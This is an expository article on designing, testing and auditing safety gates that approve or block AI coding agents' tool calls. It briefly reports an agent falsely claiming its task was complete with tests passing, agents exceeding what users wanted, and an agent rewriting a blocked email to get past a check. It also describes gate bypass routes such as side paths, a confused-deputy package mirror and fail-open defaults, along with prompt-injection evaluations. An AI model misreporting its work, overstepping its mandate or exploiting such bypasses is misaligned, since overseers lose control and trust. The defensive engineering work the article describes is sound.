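# Auditing, Traceability and Adversarial Regression Testing of AI Safety Gates Before Deployment

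## What an AI safety gate is and what must be known before it is used

An AI safety gate is software that sits between an AI model and the effects of its output. It checks a proposed request, output or action and returns one of three verdicts: allow, block, or escalate to a person. Gates matter most for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, because the text they generate can delete a file, send a message or start a payment. The gate has to check an action before it takes effect because, unlike a bad chatbot answer that a reader can ignore, an action such as deleting a production database can cause lasting damage.

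Coding agents are a widely used example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In its "auto mode", a software gate gives or withholds most of these approvals instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan did so by November. Anyone who relies on this gate needs reasons to trust it that are separate from their reasons to trust the model behind it.

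### From proposed call to recorded outcome

A gate decision starts when the agent proposes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments (for example, to run a specific shell command or write specific text to a file). The decision point, the part of the gate that holds the policy, computes a verdict from the call and any context it receives. The enforcement point, which sits between the agent and the tool, applies the verdict by forwarding the call, refusing it, or holding it until a person answers. The gate then stores a decision record with the inputs, the verdict and the outcome.

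Security engineers separate the decision to allow or block an action from its enforcement because either can fail on its own. A correct decision has no effect if nothing enforces it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies this separation to AI agents. It treats the model's output as a proposal, which is an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself.

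By that standard, an instruction in a prompt is not a gate, although teams often treat it as one. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents a 278-word file of rules and set boundaries they were not supposed to cross. The gate was a simple filter, with no model in it, in front of a mock web service. In 90 steps behind the gate, one agent tried to cross five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked all 11 of its requests, including those it made with the rules file present. With no gate and a neutral text in place of the rules, requests of the same kind reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The evidence is thin, since this is a single-author preprint with 15 runs per condition at the boundaries. Because of an error in the run script, the rules file was also never tested at the web boundaries without the gate, so the study does not show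 how far the file restrains an agent by itself.

The placement of an enforcement point limits what it can do. Surapani and colleagues describe six placements, from a guard beside the model to the service that carries out the operation, and find a trade-off between information and control across them. A gate close to the model has the most information about the task but the least power to stop a call, since calls that take another route bypass it. A gate close to the resource enforces a strong boundary but has little information about the purpose of the call. For example, an operating-system sandbox can prevent a mass deletion but cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers.

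### Fixed rules, a trained classifier and two kinds of error

Gates for agents commonly combine a rule layer with a classifier layer. The rule layer applies fixed conditions, so the same input always gets the same verdict. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), these conditions are small Python functions that test a tool's arguments and the state of a database before an action runs. The classifier layer is a trained model that judges whether an action is dangerous. It is needed because nobody can list every harmful shell command in advance. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a gate for coding agents that combines both approaches. It intercepts system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system. A preset profile decides the cases it covers, and a language model judges whether the other calls are necessary and safe.

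Claude Code's auto mode has the same build, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets it out in three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, pass at once. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules, except rules so broad that they would permit arbitrary code.
- Edits to files inside the project directory pass without a classifier call, on the reasoning that the user can review them through version control.
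- Everything else, including shell commands, web fetches and work outside the project, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only when it flags an action does a second stage reason about the case at length.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent's arguments could not cause the classifier to make a bad decision.

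A gate can make two kinds of error: a missed block (false negative), where it allows a dangerous action, and a false block (false positive), where it stops a harmless one. Anthropic measured both for a two-stage gate. The full pipeline blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It allowed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, so adding the second stage reduced false blocks but increased missed ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change is not consent to overwrite the shared history.

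Either error rate is almost meaningless without the other, because a gate that allows everything has no false blocks. *SkillGate* (2026) presents a scanner for malicious add-ons to coding agents. A competing scanner wrongly flagged only 0.73% of harmless files, compared with SkillGate's 1.13%, because it rarely flagged anything.

### A coding agent's gate in one formula

A simplified gate for a coding agent makes the remaining questions concrete. For every tool call it establishes four yes-or-no facts:

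- A: the session is authenticated, so the gate knows on whose behalf the agent acts.
- S: the target is in scope, meaning that the file, repository or server belongs to the task.
- P: a person has approved this call.
- F: the classifier has flagged the call as dangerous.

The rule that combines them is

**allow = A AND (S OR P) AND NOT F**

The gate allows a call only when authentication succeeds, no flag is raised, and the call is either in scope or approved. Three of the 16 possible combinations of these four facts lead to "allow". Suppose the user asks for a repair to a failing test. An edit to a file in the repository is in scope and runs. Deleting a branch on a shared server is out of scope, so the gate escalates the call, which runs only if a person approves it. An upload of the project's passwords to an outside website draws a flag, and the gate blocks it even if someone has approved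 it. Auto mode now has a comparable category of "hard denies", which the user can carry out only by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. The rule layer supplies A, S and P, and the classifier supplies F. The formula is exact, although F is a statistical judgement.

P deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown a plainly dangerous command in place of one permission prompt in the middle of a coding session. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. A true P means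 only that somebody clicked "approve". The same limit applies to the core of *Agenra* (2026), a gate with far stronger guarantees, whose properties its developers proved mathematically. It checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

### Complete mediation and failing closed

The formula protects only against calls that reach it. Complete mediation is the requirement that every action pass through the gate, with no other route to the same effect. *CONTINUITY* (2026) demonstrates the need for this with a deliberate side path in a reference implementation. The forbidden effect occurred even though every check on the normal path worked as specified. Such paths are easy to overlook in practice. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a gate that intercepts tool calls receives only the actions an agent declares. If the declared action is "run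 this script", the call does not include the files the script opens or the connections it makes.

Whether a gate mediates every path from agent to system depends on the particular installation, so the paths must be counted on each one. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an operating-system kernel, originally claimed 123 paths, all of them mediated. A later count on the running system found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated, and the claim was withdrawn. The corrected count is more useful than the original because it identifies the surfaces on which the gate can be trusted and those on which it cannot yet be. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) likewise treats mediation as a condition that the deployment must secure, since no proof about the gate's own code can establish it. Its tool for finding calls that bypass the gate misses calls that a program assembles while running and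 calls inside third-party libraries. A stronger measure is to have the operating system block the tool process from every network destination except the gate.

An action can pass the gate without being judged by the classifier. In auto mode, the rule layer allows edits inside the project directory, and the classifier never judges them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) kept this exemption when it ran auto mode in its comparison of approval systems. In the formula, F stays false for these edits because nothing has computed it. The exemption may be sensible, but an error rate measured on the classifier alone does not cover these edits.

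A gate that fails closed blocks the call whenever it crashes, times out or lacks information. If missing values count as false, a missing A blocks the call, and a missing S or P can never help it through. A missing F has the opposite effect because the formula negates it. When the classifier times out, F counts as false, NOT F is true, and the call can run. The safe default for F is therefore true. Initialising all four variables to false is a natural habit for programmers, but it makes the gate fail open when its classifier is down.

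If a gate fails closed, each outage causes a run of false blocks, and users who see too many of them look for a way to turn the gate off. Auto mode also limits agents that keep attempting blocked actions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and hands control to the user, or ends the process in automated runs, where no user is present.

### Three questions to answer before relying on a gate

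**Did the designers write the right rule?** The formula lets an authenticated agent delete any file in scope without asking anyone, unless the classifier flags the deletion. That may be acceptable for a repository with backups but not for a directory of customer data. Comparing the code with the formula cannot show whether the rule is right, because code can implement a bad rule correctly. Agenra's proofs also have this limit. They cover the authorization core, but not the declarations of where data come from or the verdicts of scanners and reviewers, which must be trusted.

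**Does the gate implement the rule?** Suppose a programmer leaves out the brackets and writes A AND S OR P AND NOT F. Most programming languages evaluate AND before OR, so the gate now allows a call if it is authenticated and in scope, or if it is approved and not flagged. It therefore allows flagged calls that are authenticated and in scope, and unflagged, approved calls from unauthenticated sessions. The gate now allows seven of the 16 combinations instead of three. Every call that should run still runs, so a demonstration on ordinary work would not reveal the error.

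**Can someone reconstruct a decision later?** If the record of a call contains the verdict "allow" but omits S and P, an auditor cannot tell whether the call needed a person's approval or received it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. Under the paper's definition, checking a policy against a record can show that the system complied, that it violated the policy, or that the question is undecidable because a required field is missing.

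A gate that blocks well still needs such a record, because someone may dispute a block, and an allowed action may turn out to have been harmful. Keeping the record need not slow the gate much. Aegis, a gate by members of the same group, wrote a cryptographically signed record while adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is useful evidence of feasibility. It also blocked all 48 attacks and 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but its developers hand-picked the attacks, so the perfect score on them is weak evidence that it would block others.

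The evidence must also come from a source the agent cannot write to. In Dhuri's study, one agent working under the rules file reported in 11 of 36 steps that its task was complete with all tests passing, while fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests passed. The agent's own tests had passed, as it reported, but that did not show whether the finished work was correct.

### What a good benchmark score for the model leaves open

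Developers usually support a claim of safety with the model's benchmark results. A good score means that the model seldom proposed or carried out dangerous actions on the benchmark's tasks. This is useful because it means the gate has fewer dangerous actions to catch. But the benchmark does not contain the deployment's own definition of scope, so it cannot show that the gate's rule is right. It also may not run the gate's code, so it can miss the error with the missing brackets, and it leaves no record of decisions in the deployed system. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping study of 262 papers on validating agents. They argue that failures often arise from interactions among the planner, memory, tools and users, which tests of a single component do not detect.

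Even with the gate switched on, a test can measure mostly the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, with hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, and Anthropic says that the results measure the underlying model and not the complete set of safeguards. In the same evaluation, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with the automatic review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. If the review accounts for the difference, it stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The Claude runs cannot provide such an estimate for auto mode, because almost no attacks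 succeeded even without permission checks.

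## Turning hazards into requirements that can be traced and tested

The right rule for a gate depends on what its designers want to prevent, so they start by listing the harms. Engineers of aircraft and other safety-critical systems have methods for this. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), suits gates well. Unlike older methods, which focus on components that might fail, STPA focuses on commands that could lead to harm even if every component works as designed. A gate can cause such harm when it correctly applies a rule whose writers overlooked a case.

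The analyst first names the losses and hazards, then models who controls what, looks for unsafe commands, and works out how each could arise. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), starting early lets the results shape the design, but a team can also analyse a system that is already in use.

### From a loss to an unsafe verdict

In STPA, a loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the coding agent with the one-line formula, one of each might read:

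- Loss L1: outsiders obtain the organisation's confidential code or passwords.
- Hazard H1: project data travel to an external host that is not on the session's approved list.

H1 does not name a faulty component or use the word "unsafe". Leveson and Thomas warn against doing either when stating a hazard. Naming a cause too early makes other causes easy to overlook, and "the agent makes an unsafe connection" does not specify which connections are unsafe.

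Suppose the agent works in a sandbox that blocks direct internet connections but lets it reach an internal package mirror, a server that many teams share and that fetches software from outside on request. A call to the mirror can open an outside connection that the agent could not open itself. Surapani and colleagues discuss the general form of this problem, traditionally called the "confused deputy", in which an intermediary acts with authority that the original requester may not have. The one-line formula does not catch it because the mirror belongs to the task. The call therefore counts as in scope (S) and runs unless the classifier flags it.

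In STPA terms, the gate is a controller and its verdicts are control actions. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which look like this for a gate:

| Unsafe control action | Example with the shared mirror |
|---|---|
| The gate gives permission when this is unsafe | It allows a call that makes the mirror contact an unapproved host |
| The gate withholds permission when the action is needed | It blocks the call that would cancel a transfer already under way |
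| The verdict comes too early or too late | It approves an address before the mirror follows a redirect elsewhere, or blocks the call after the data have left |
| A block ends too soon or lasts too long | A block on the session lapses while a transfer is still in the queue, or a block on the mirror outlasts the incident and keeps out security updates |

The last type applies only to commands with a duration, such as a standing block on a session or a server, and not to a verdict on a single call. The second type is easy to neglect because a false block usually looks like a nuisance, but here it leaves the hazard in place.

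Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, but this doesn't mean an analyst will think of every situation under each type. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a generic coding agent inside an AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. In one of their findings, the oversight team orders an agent's shutdown only after the agent has produced harmful output. No component fails in this case; either the decision procedure takes too long or the warning sits in a queue.

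The analysis can also cover the gate's own components. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four types to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The resulting hazards include an unlogged model call and governing principles that change between runs. Both could occur in a gate with a classifier layer, but a list of dangerous agent actions would not include them.

### A requirement that a test can fail

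A complete description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. For the first row of the table, the description is "the gate permits a call to a shared internal service when carrying out the call would connect that service to an unapproved external host (H1)". The context must describe the actual conditions, so that a tester can set them up and observe whether the gate detects them. "When the gate wrongly treats the mirror as offline" would instead describe a cause of the error, which belongs to a later step.

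Turning the sentence round gives a constraint on the gate. With a time limit and a rule for failures, it becomes a requirement:

> R1. The gate shall block an agent's call to a shared internal service if carrying out the call would connect that service to an external host that is not on the session's approved list. The gate shall return its verdict within 200 milliseconds and before the service receives the call. If the gate cannot determine every destination in that time, it shall block the call and record "destination unknown".

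The 200 milliseconds are only an example. R1 applies to the gate, so a run in which the model never attempts the call is no evidence that the gate meets the requirement. To apply the condition, the gate needs information about which hosts the mirror will contact, which may be unavailable. In that case, either the gate has to block every call to the mirror or the team has to enforce the approved list on the mirror's own outgoing connections.

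R1 also changes the formula. Let D mean that the gate has established that the call leads to no unapproved host:

**allow = A AND (S OR P) AND NOT F AND D**

Because D represents what the gate has established, a missing value counts as false and blocks the call. A person's approval cannot override D. Anyone who wants to permit a new host must add it to the list, where others can review the change.

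Many of the tests come from the last step of STPA, in which the analyst looks for reasons the gate might permit the call. For example, the gate may check only the first address, its list may be out of date, or an attacker may have altered what the mirror reports. The analyst also looks for reasons a correct block might have no effect, such as the mirror still holding an earlier copy of the call. Each of these scenarios needs at least one test, as does an ordinary call to an approved host, which must go through.

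By contrast, "the gate shall prevent harmful actions" cannot be tested until somebody decides which actions are harmful, and two testers may decide differently. It also sets no deadline, does not specify what happens on a timeout, and is satisfied by a gate that blocks everything. "The gate shall block dangerous tools" is more specific but does not cover the hazard, since the mirror is a permitted tool. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework that generates policy tests for agents, targets this problem. All its violating test cases use a permitted tool, and the violation lies in the arguments, the resource or the state at the time.

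Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, separate a safety goal from a version of it that software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting and, in the notification email, tells colleagues about the user's medical appointment. The goal is for emails to include only essential details, and no private information unless the user authorises it, but nobody can verify that a model will always follow this. The enforceable version treats event details as private from anyone not attending, and requires every call to the email tool to exclude data that is private from the recipient. In a formal model of the system, a bounded search found a counterexample without this policy and none with it. The guarantee depends on the data having correct privacy labels, which the paper proposes that tools supply.

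A precise requirement can still be wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into gate rules. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked all tools until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, such as checking a flight's status. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop because of structural defects like these. It found the defects by comparing each rule with the tool descriptions, without a proof system or further model calls.

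Structural checks do not catch a rule that works as written but blocks legitimate work. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues ran the rules over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. In one domain, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task. R1 should be tested the same way before anyone relies on it, because developers may depend on hosts that nobody thought to add to the approved list.

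### One row of a traceability matrix

A traceability matrix is a table that connects each hazard to the requirements, code and tests that deal with it. A row for R1, with invented entries and turned on its side to fit the page, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H1: project data travel to an unapproved external host |
| Requirement | R1, version 3; owner: platform security |
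| Rule or classifier version | Destination rule, version 2.4; the classifier (version 5.1) cannot override its block |
| Tests | T1 approved host; T2 unapproved host; T3 redirect to an unapproved host; T4 mirror does not answer; T5 verdict within 200 ms; T6 earlier copy of the call in the queue |
| Result | Gate build 118: T1, T2, T4, T5 and T6 passed; T3 failed |
| Open defects | Defect 31: the rule does not check the destination of a redirect |

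The gate passed five of the six tests but does not meet R1, because the failed test shows a way to reach H1. A summary such as "83% of tests passed" would not show that R1 is unmet.

The version numbers matter because a result applies only to the software that produced it. A requirement can be linked to the lines of code that implement a rule, but a classifier has no such lines, so the link has to be to the whole model version and its results on a stated set of cases. A new classifier makes all those results out of date, and a new version of the agent can too. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a model upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring remains calibrated to the old model. It therefore makes sense to record the agent's version with any result that depends on its behaviour.

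The row should also name the owner. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found descriptions of access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes, but no statement of who writes the policy each one enforces. If nobody owns the approved list, exceptions can accumulate until R1 protects very little, even though it still passes all its tests.

Forward links connect each hazard to its requirement, and then to the code, tests and results. Following them reveals hazards that have no requirement and requirements that have no test. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) presents a tool for this kind of verification and validation (V&V). Developers mark each test with a requirement's identifier, and the tool scans the project to build the links, because links that people maintain by hand go out of date. If a requirement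 calls for a test but no test carries its identifier, the tool reports "inconclusive". This is safer than omitting the requirement from the report, because readers would probably take its absence for a pass.

Backward links run from code and tests to the requirement that explains them. Suppose a reviewer finds a line in the gate that exempts the build server from the destination rule, and no requirement mentions it. Someone has to decide whether the line is left over from debugging, and therefore a hole in the gate, or meets a real need that nobody wrote down. Similarly, if a test has no requirement, nobody knows whether its failure should stop a release. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, makes links in both directions an explicit objective.

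*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the same two checks to rules generated from a written policy. Coverage means that every relevant requirement has a rule, and faithfulness means that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. To test faithfulness, the pipeline gives a translator only the formal rule and its clause number, has the translator describe the rule's effect in ordinary language, and compares that description with the original clause. Hiding the clause keeps the translator from repeating what the rule was supposed to mean.

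A test can be linked to requirement R1 without checking anything important, so a person has to read it. The survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) found that systems in which a language model generates the tests outright do not record which requirement each test covers. A team that uses such a system for its gate has to add these links itself.

### Which governance norms a gate can enforce

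Some requirements come from laws, standards and company policies instead of a hazard analysis. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for translating them into controls. Koch observes that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems, contain no executable rules, so an organisation can comply while its agent runs without meaningful controls.

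The method has five steps. The team extracts the objective from the text and rewrites it as a control with seven fields: who acts, the type of action, the resource it affects, the precondition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the accountable owner. It then judges whether software can enforce the control while the agent runs, assigns it to a layer, and specifies the evidence and the owner. Koch distinguishes four layers:

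- governance objectives, such as thresholds and permitted exceptions
- design-time constraints, such as which tools the agent has at all
- runtime controls, which include the gate
- assurance, such as audits and incident reviews

A control suits the gate if the relevant facts are observable before the action, the rule is precise, and a later review would come too late to prevent the harm. Koch's worked example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" suits the gate because the gate can compare the vendor with a list. Human approval for purchases above an illustrative €5,000 is also suitable. Koch assigns "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable" to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions instead. Proportionality and societal impact also don't suit the gate. All three require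 somebody to weigh circumstances, and a fixed rule would replace that judgement with something much narrower.

R1 meets these criteria only if the mirror's destinations are visible in advance. Otherwise the control belongs in the network's design, however clearly R1 is worded. Koch's seven fields would add the evidence to R1, but they do not include a time limit or the behaviour on failure, and a gate needs both. Koch's design method is also untested in practice: it was based on public summaries of the ISO standards and is presented without measurements from a deployment.

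*Governance-as-Code* (2026) goes further than Koch in turning norms into numbers. It translates Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act into 43 criteria that a machine can check, and includes eight numerical proxies for fairness. The paper concedes that these proxies will miss biases they do not measure, but defends them as a minimum whose thresholds are open to challenge. The two approaches are compatible if the proxies are used in a periodic audit, where Koch would put much of the fairness requirement. Using them to allow or block individual actions would be harder to defend.

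Some norms are precise enough for a gate to enforce but apply to a sequence of actions rather than a single one. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, against the stream of events in an agent's run, because a filter that examines each message separately cannot express them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) evaluates the path an agent has taken so far and compares the risk of a violation with a budget that the organisation sets. A gate that enforces such a rule needs a record of earlier calls, and its tests must include whole histories of calls. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also notes that attackers may target the policy engine, since a compromised engine could approve prohibited actions.

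The weakest of all these translations is the first, from the legal text to the obligation. In *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), every constraint specifies its source, the condition to check, where to check it and how to respond to a violation. An auditor can then trace a runtime check back to, say, Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. But the architecture cannot establish whether the constraint captures what a regulator understands by that article. Besanson notes that if the condition misses a class of harmful actions, people will be auditing the system against the wrong specification.

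### The dispute over incomplete specifications

Critics of this approach can argue that nobody can list every danger. An agent meets situations its designers did not foresee, and the same command may be routine in one project and destructive in another. Mirto and colleagues argue similarly that classical testing assumes requirements describe inputs and outputs explicitly, whereas goals such as "use tools safely" are partial and depend on context. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a narrow task because they consider precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents too difficult to state. A coding agent is closer to a general-purpose agent than to their calendar agent.

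A gate does not need a definition of "dangerous", although the objection is right about that word. Its designers can specify bounded invariants, which are conditions that must hold for a defined set of actions, and state what those invariants do not cover. R1 is such an invariant. It applies whether the agent is repairing a test or writing a game, and checking it does not require judging the purpose of the connection.

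In experiments, such conditions can prevent many violations. *LEANGUARD* (2026) is a gate whose policy is written in the proof language Lean. On a customer-service benchmark, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it, and their task success did not change significantly when the gate gave them feedback. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that change data in the airline domain, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop domain. These figures count violations of the clauses that the researchers had encoded, so they don't measure harms that the policy left out.

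In an attack test on a banking agent, Yu and colleagues' gate refused every payment to the attacker's account across 288 combinations of task and attack. In eight of them, however, the agent diverted the payment to the wrong person, someone the account holder had paid before. The gate worked as specified in these cases, because the policy permits payments to known payees.

A gate can also score well when its invariants leave out much of the policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, re-examined a gate for agents that handle medical records. Its developers had written a policy of 88 rules, expanded with STPA, and had implemented 23 of them by hand. They reported 0% unsafe runs with the gate on, but counted a run as unsafe only if it violated one of those 23 rules. Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate more of the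 policy and applied the resulting rules to the same recorded runs. The new rules would have blocked 42 of the 49 adversarial runs.

That does not prove that 42 runs were dangerous. On ordinary tasks, the new rules also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Many of these runs may simply have lacked a confirmation step that the tasks never required, since the benchmark had no safety policy of its own. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules enforce, but not whether agents could still complete their work. Adding rules leaves less of the policy unenforced, but it can make the gate unusable.

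The reply to the objection therefore holds only if the organisation records the remainder as carefully as the invariants. For R1, the remainder would include data that the agent sends to approved hosts, harmful code that it writes inside the project, and anything that it only tells the user. Each item needs an owner and a treatment. The classifier may cover the first, with an error rate measured on such cases, and code review may cover the second. A gate that checks only tool calls cannot cover the third, so the organisation has to control it elsewhere or explicitly accept the risk.

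## What the record of a gate decision must contain

An auditor checking whether the gate met R1 on a particular call has to rely on the decision record, because the call is over and the agent's session may no longer exist. A log line such as "shell command, blocked, 10:04" shows that the gate was running, but not which command the agent proposed, whose task it was working on or which rule blocked the command.

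### The fields and the questions they answer

The record needs the tool's name and complete arguments to show what the agent tried to do, because "shell command" could describe either a test run or an upload of the whole repository. These should be the arguments the enforcement point received. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an early draft submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, says each tool or service should record the request as observed at its own boundary, "not as reported by the Agent". For a rule like R1, the record also needs the hosts the call would reach and the class of data it would send.

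A second group of fields records the chain of authority: the user, the agent, any sub-agents between them and the call, and the user's message that started the work. In the format that Kuehlewind and Birkholz sketch, nobody further down the chain may remove or reorder earlier links. A valid credential does not replace this chain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may record that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the message. Surapani and colleagues call it an "attribution gap" when a call is authenticated but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Sharing one credential among agents is enough to create this gap.

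Even in an unbroken chain, a signature made with the user's key shows only that the key's holder delegated authority. Surapani and colleagues note that it cannot show that the person foresaw this particular call, because a model used probabilistic reasoning to turn an instruction such as "repair the failing test" into a command.

The record should give the grounds for the decision, which are the values of A, S, P, F and D, the rule that matched, and the classifier's score and threshold. For each of the five facts, it should hold both what the gate found and the value it used. F defaults to true during an outage, so "F = true" alone could mean that the call was flagged as dangerous or that the classifier was down, and these need different fixes. For calls exempt from the classifier, the entry for F should read "not run", because "false" would suggest that the classifier had run and not flagged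 them. The score shows how close a call came to being flagged. With a threshold of 0.70, scores of 0.02 and 0.69 both leave F false, but lowering the threshold slightly would flag only the second call.

These values mean little without the versions of the rules, approved list, classifier, classifier prompt, agent model and configuration that produced them. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, counts logs without a link to the system's version as a traceability gap because nobody can reproduce the result. A model's name may be too vague to identify its version. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format with separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that the provider used. In its example, a general model name resolves to a version dated 1 July 2026. Both fields are optional in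 this format, but a gate with a hosted classifier should make them mandatory.

The last group contains the verdict, any human approval, and the outcome. For a blocked call, the record should include whether the target service received it anyway, and for an allowed call, whether it succeeded and what it changed.

### A blocked call, recorded in full

Suppose a user asks the coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent decides that it needs a newer version of a library and tells the shared package mirror to fetch it from a host that is not on the approved list. With invented values, the record could look like this:

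| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | dec-4471; opened 10:04:12.310, closed 10:04:12.394 |
| Earlier attempt | none |
| Tool and arguments | shell: `mirror-fetch parser-lib 2.1 --from host-b` |
| Target and destinations | internal package mirror; host-b |
| Data class | internal (package name and project name) |
| User's request | message 88: "Repair the failing parser test" |
| Chain of authority | user u-17, coding agent a-3, sub-agent a-3.2 |
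| Credential | session token 905, issued to a-3.2 alone |
| A (authenticated) | true |
| S (in scope) | true; the mirror belongs to the task |
| P (approved) | false; no approval requested |
| F (flagged) | false; classifier ran, score 0.31, threshold 0.70 |
| D (approved hosts only) | false; host-b is not on the list |
| Rule matched | R1, version 3 |
| Gate versions | build 118; destination rule 2.4; approved list revision 57; configuration 22 |
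| Classifier | version 5.1 requested and used; prompt revision 9; input stored as in-4471 |
| Agent | model version 8.2; system prompt revision 14 |
| Verdict | block, after 84 milliseconds |
| Human decision | none; an approval cannot override D |
| Enforcement | call refused; no matching request in the mirror's own log |
| Reply to the agent | "Destination not on the approved list" |
| What followed | agent used the library version already on the mirror; allowed as dec-4472 |

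In the formula, A AND (S OR P) AND NOT F is true, so D alone blocked the call. If host-b turns out to be a legitimate source, it can be added to the approved list without changing the classifier. The record also shows that the classifier alone would have let this call through. The line about the mirror's log comes from outside the gate, so it is better evidence that the block was enforced than the gate's own statement.

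### Retries, timeouts and periods without a gate

A log that contains only allowed actions can make an evasion look like ordinary work. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. If the log contains only these two actions, an auditor cannot know that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. The rewrite may have removed the problem or merely disguised it, and an auditor needs both versions and a link between them to tell which. Auditors can find false blocks only by examining blocked calls, which also supply cases for later regression tests.

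Timeouts and crashes need records because they show whether the gate fails closed in practice. A gate that writes its record only after reaching a verdict leaves no record if it crashes first. It should therefore open the record when the call arrives and close it when the outcome is known, as the two times in the example show. A record left open then marks an interrupted decision. Nian and colleagues suggest similar entry and exit markers for each phase of an agent's run, because without them a phase that never happened looks the same as one that wasn't recorded. They consider the measurement problem unsolved.

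Overrides and configuration changes alter what the gate will permit next. Suppose an administrator adds host-b to the approved list at 10:10, the agent's call goes through at 10:11, and the administrator removes the entry at 10:12. The record of the call shows nothing wrong, because host-b was on the list at the time. Only the records of the two list changes show that host-b was approved just long enough for the call to go through. Kuehlewind and Birkholz define a separate record type for such events, containing the previous state, the new state, the trigger and the person or system responsible. By reading these records in sequence, an auditor can work out which permissions were in force at any moment.

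A gate that has been switched off writes no records, so its log looks the same as if no requests had arrived. Another component therefore has to log when the gate stops and starts. Auditors can also compare the gate's records with the target services' logs. Any agent request that appears in those logs without a matching decision record bypassed the gate. This check fails if the service does not keep an accurate log, a case that Kuehlewind and Birkholz say their architecture does not solve. It also fails if the gate records only a sample of its decisions, because a missing record may be one that was not sampled. *ComplianceAtlas* treats sampling-only logging as a gap in its own right.

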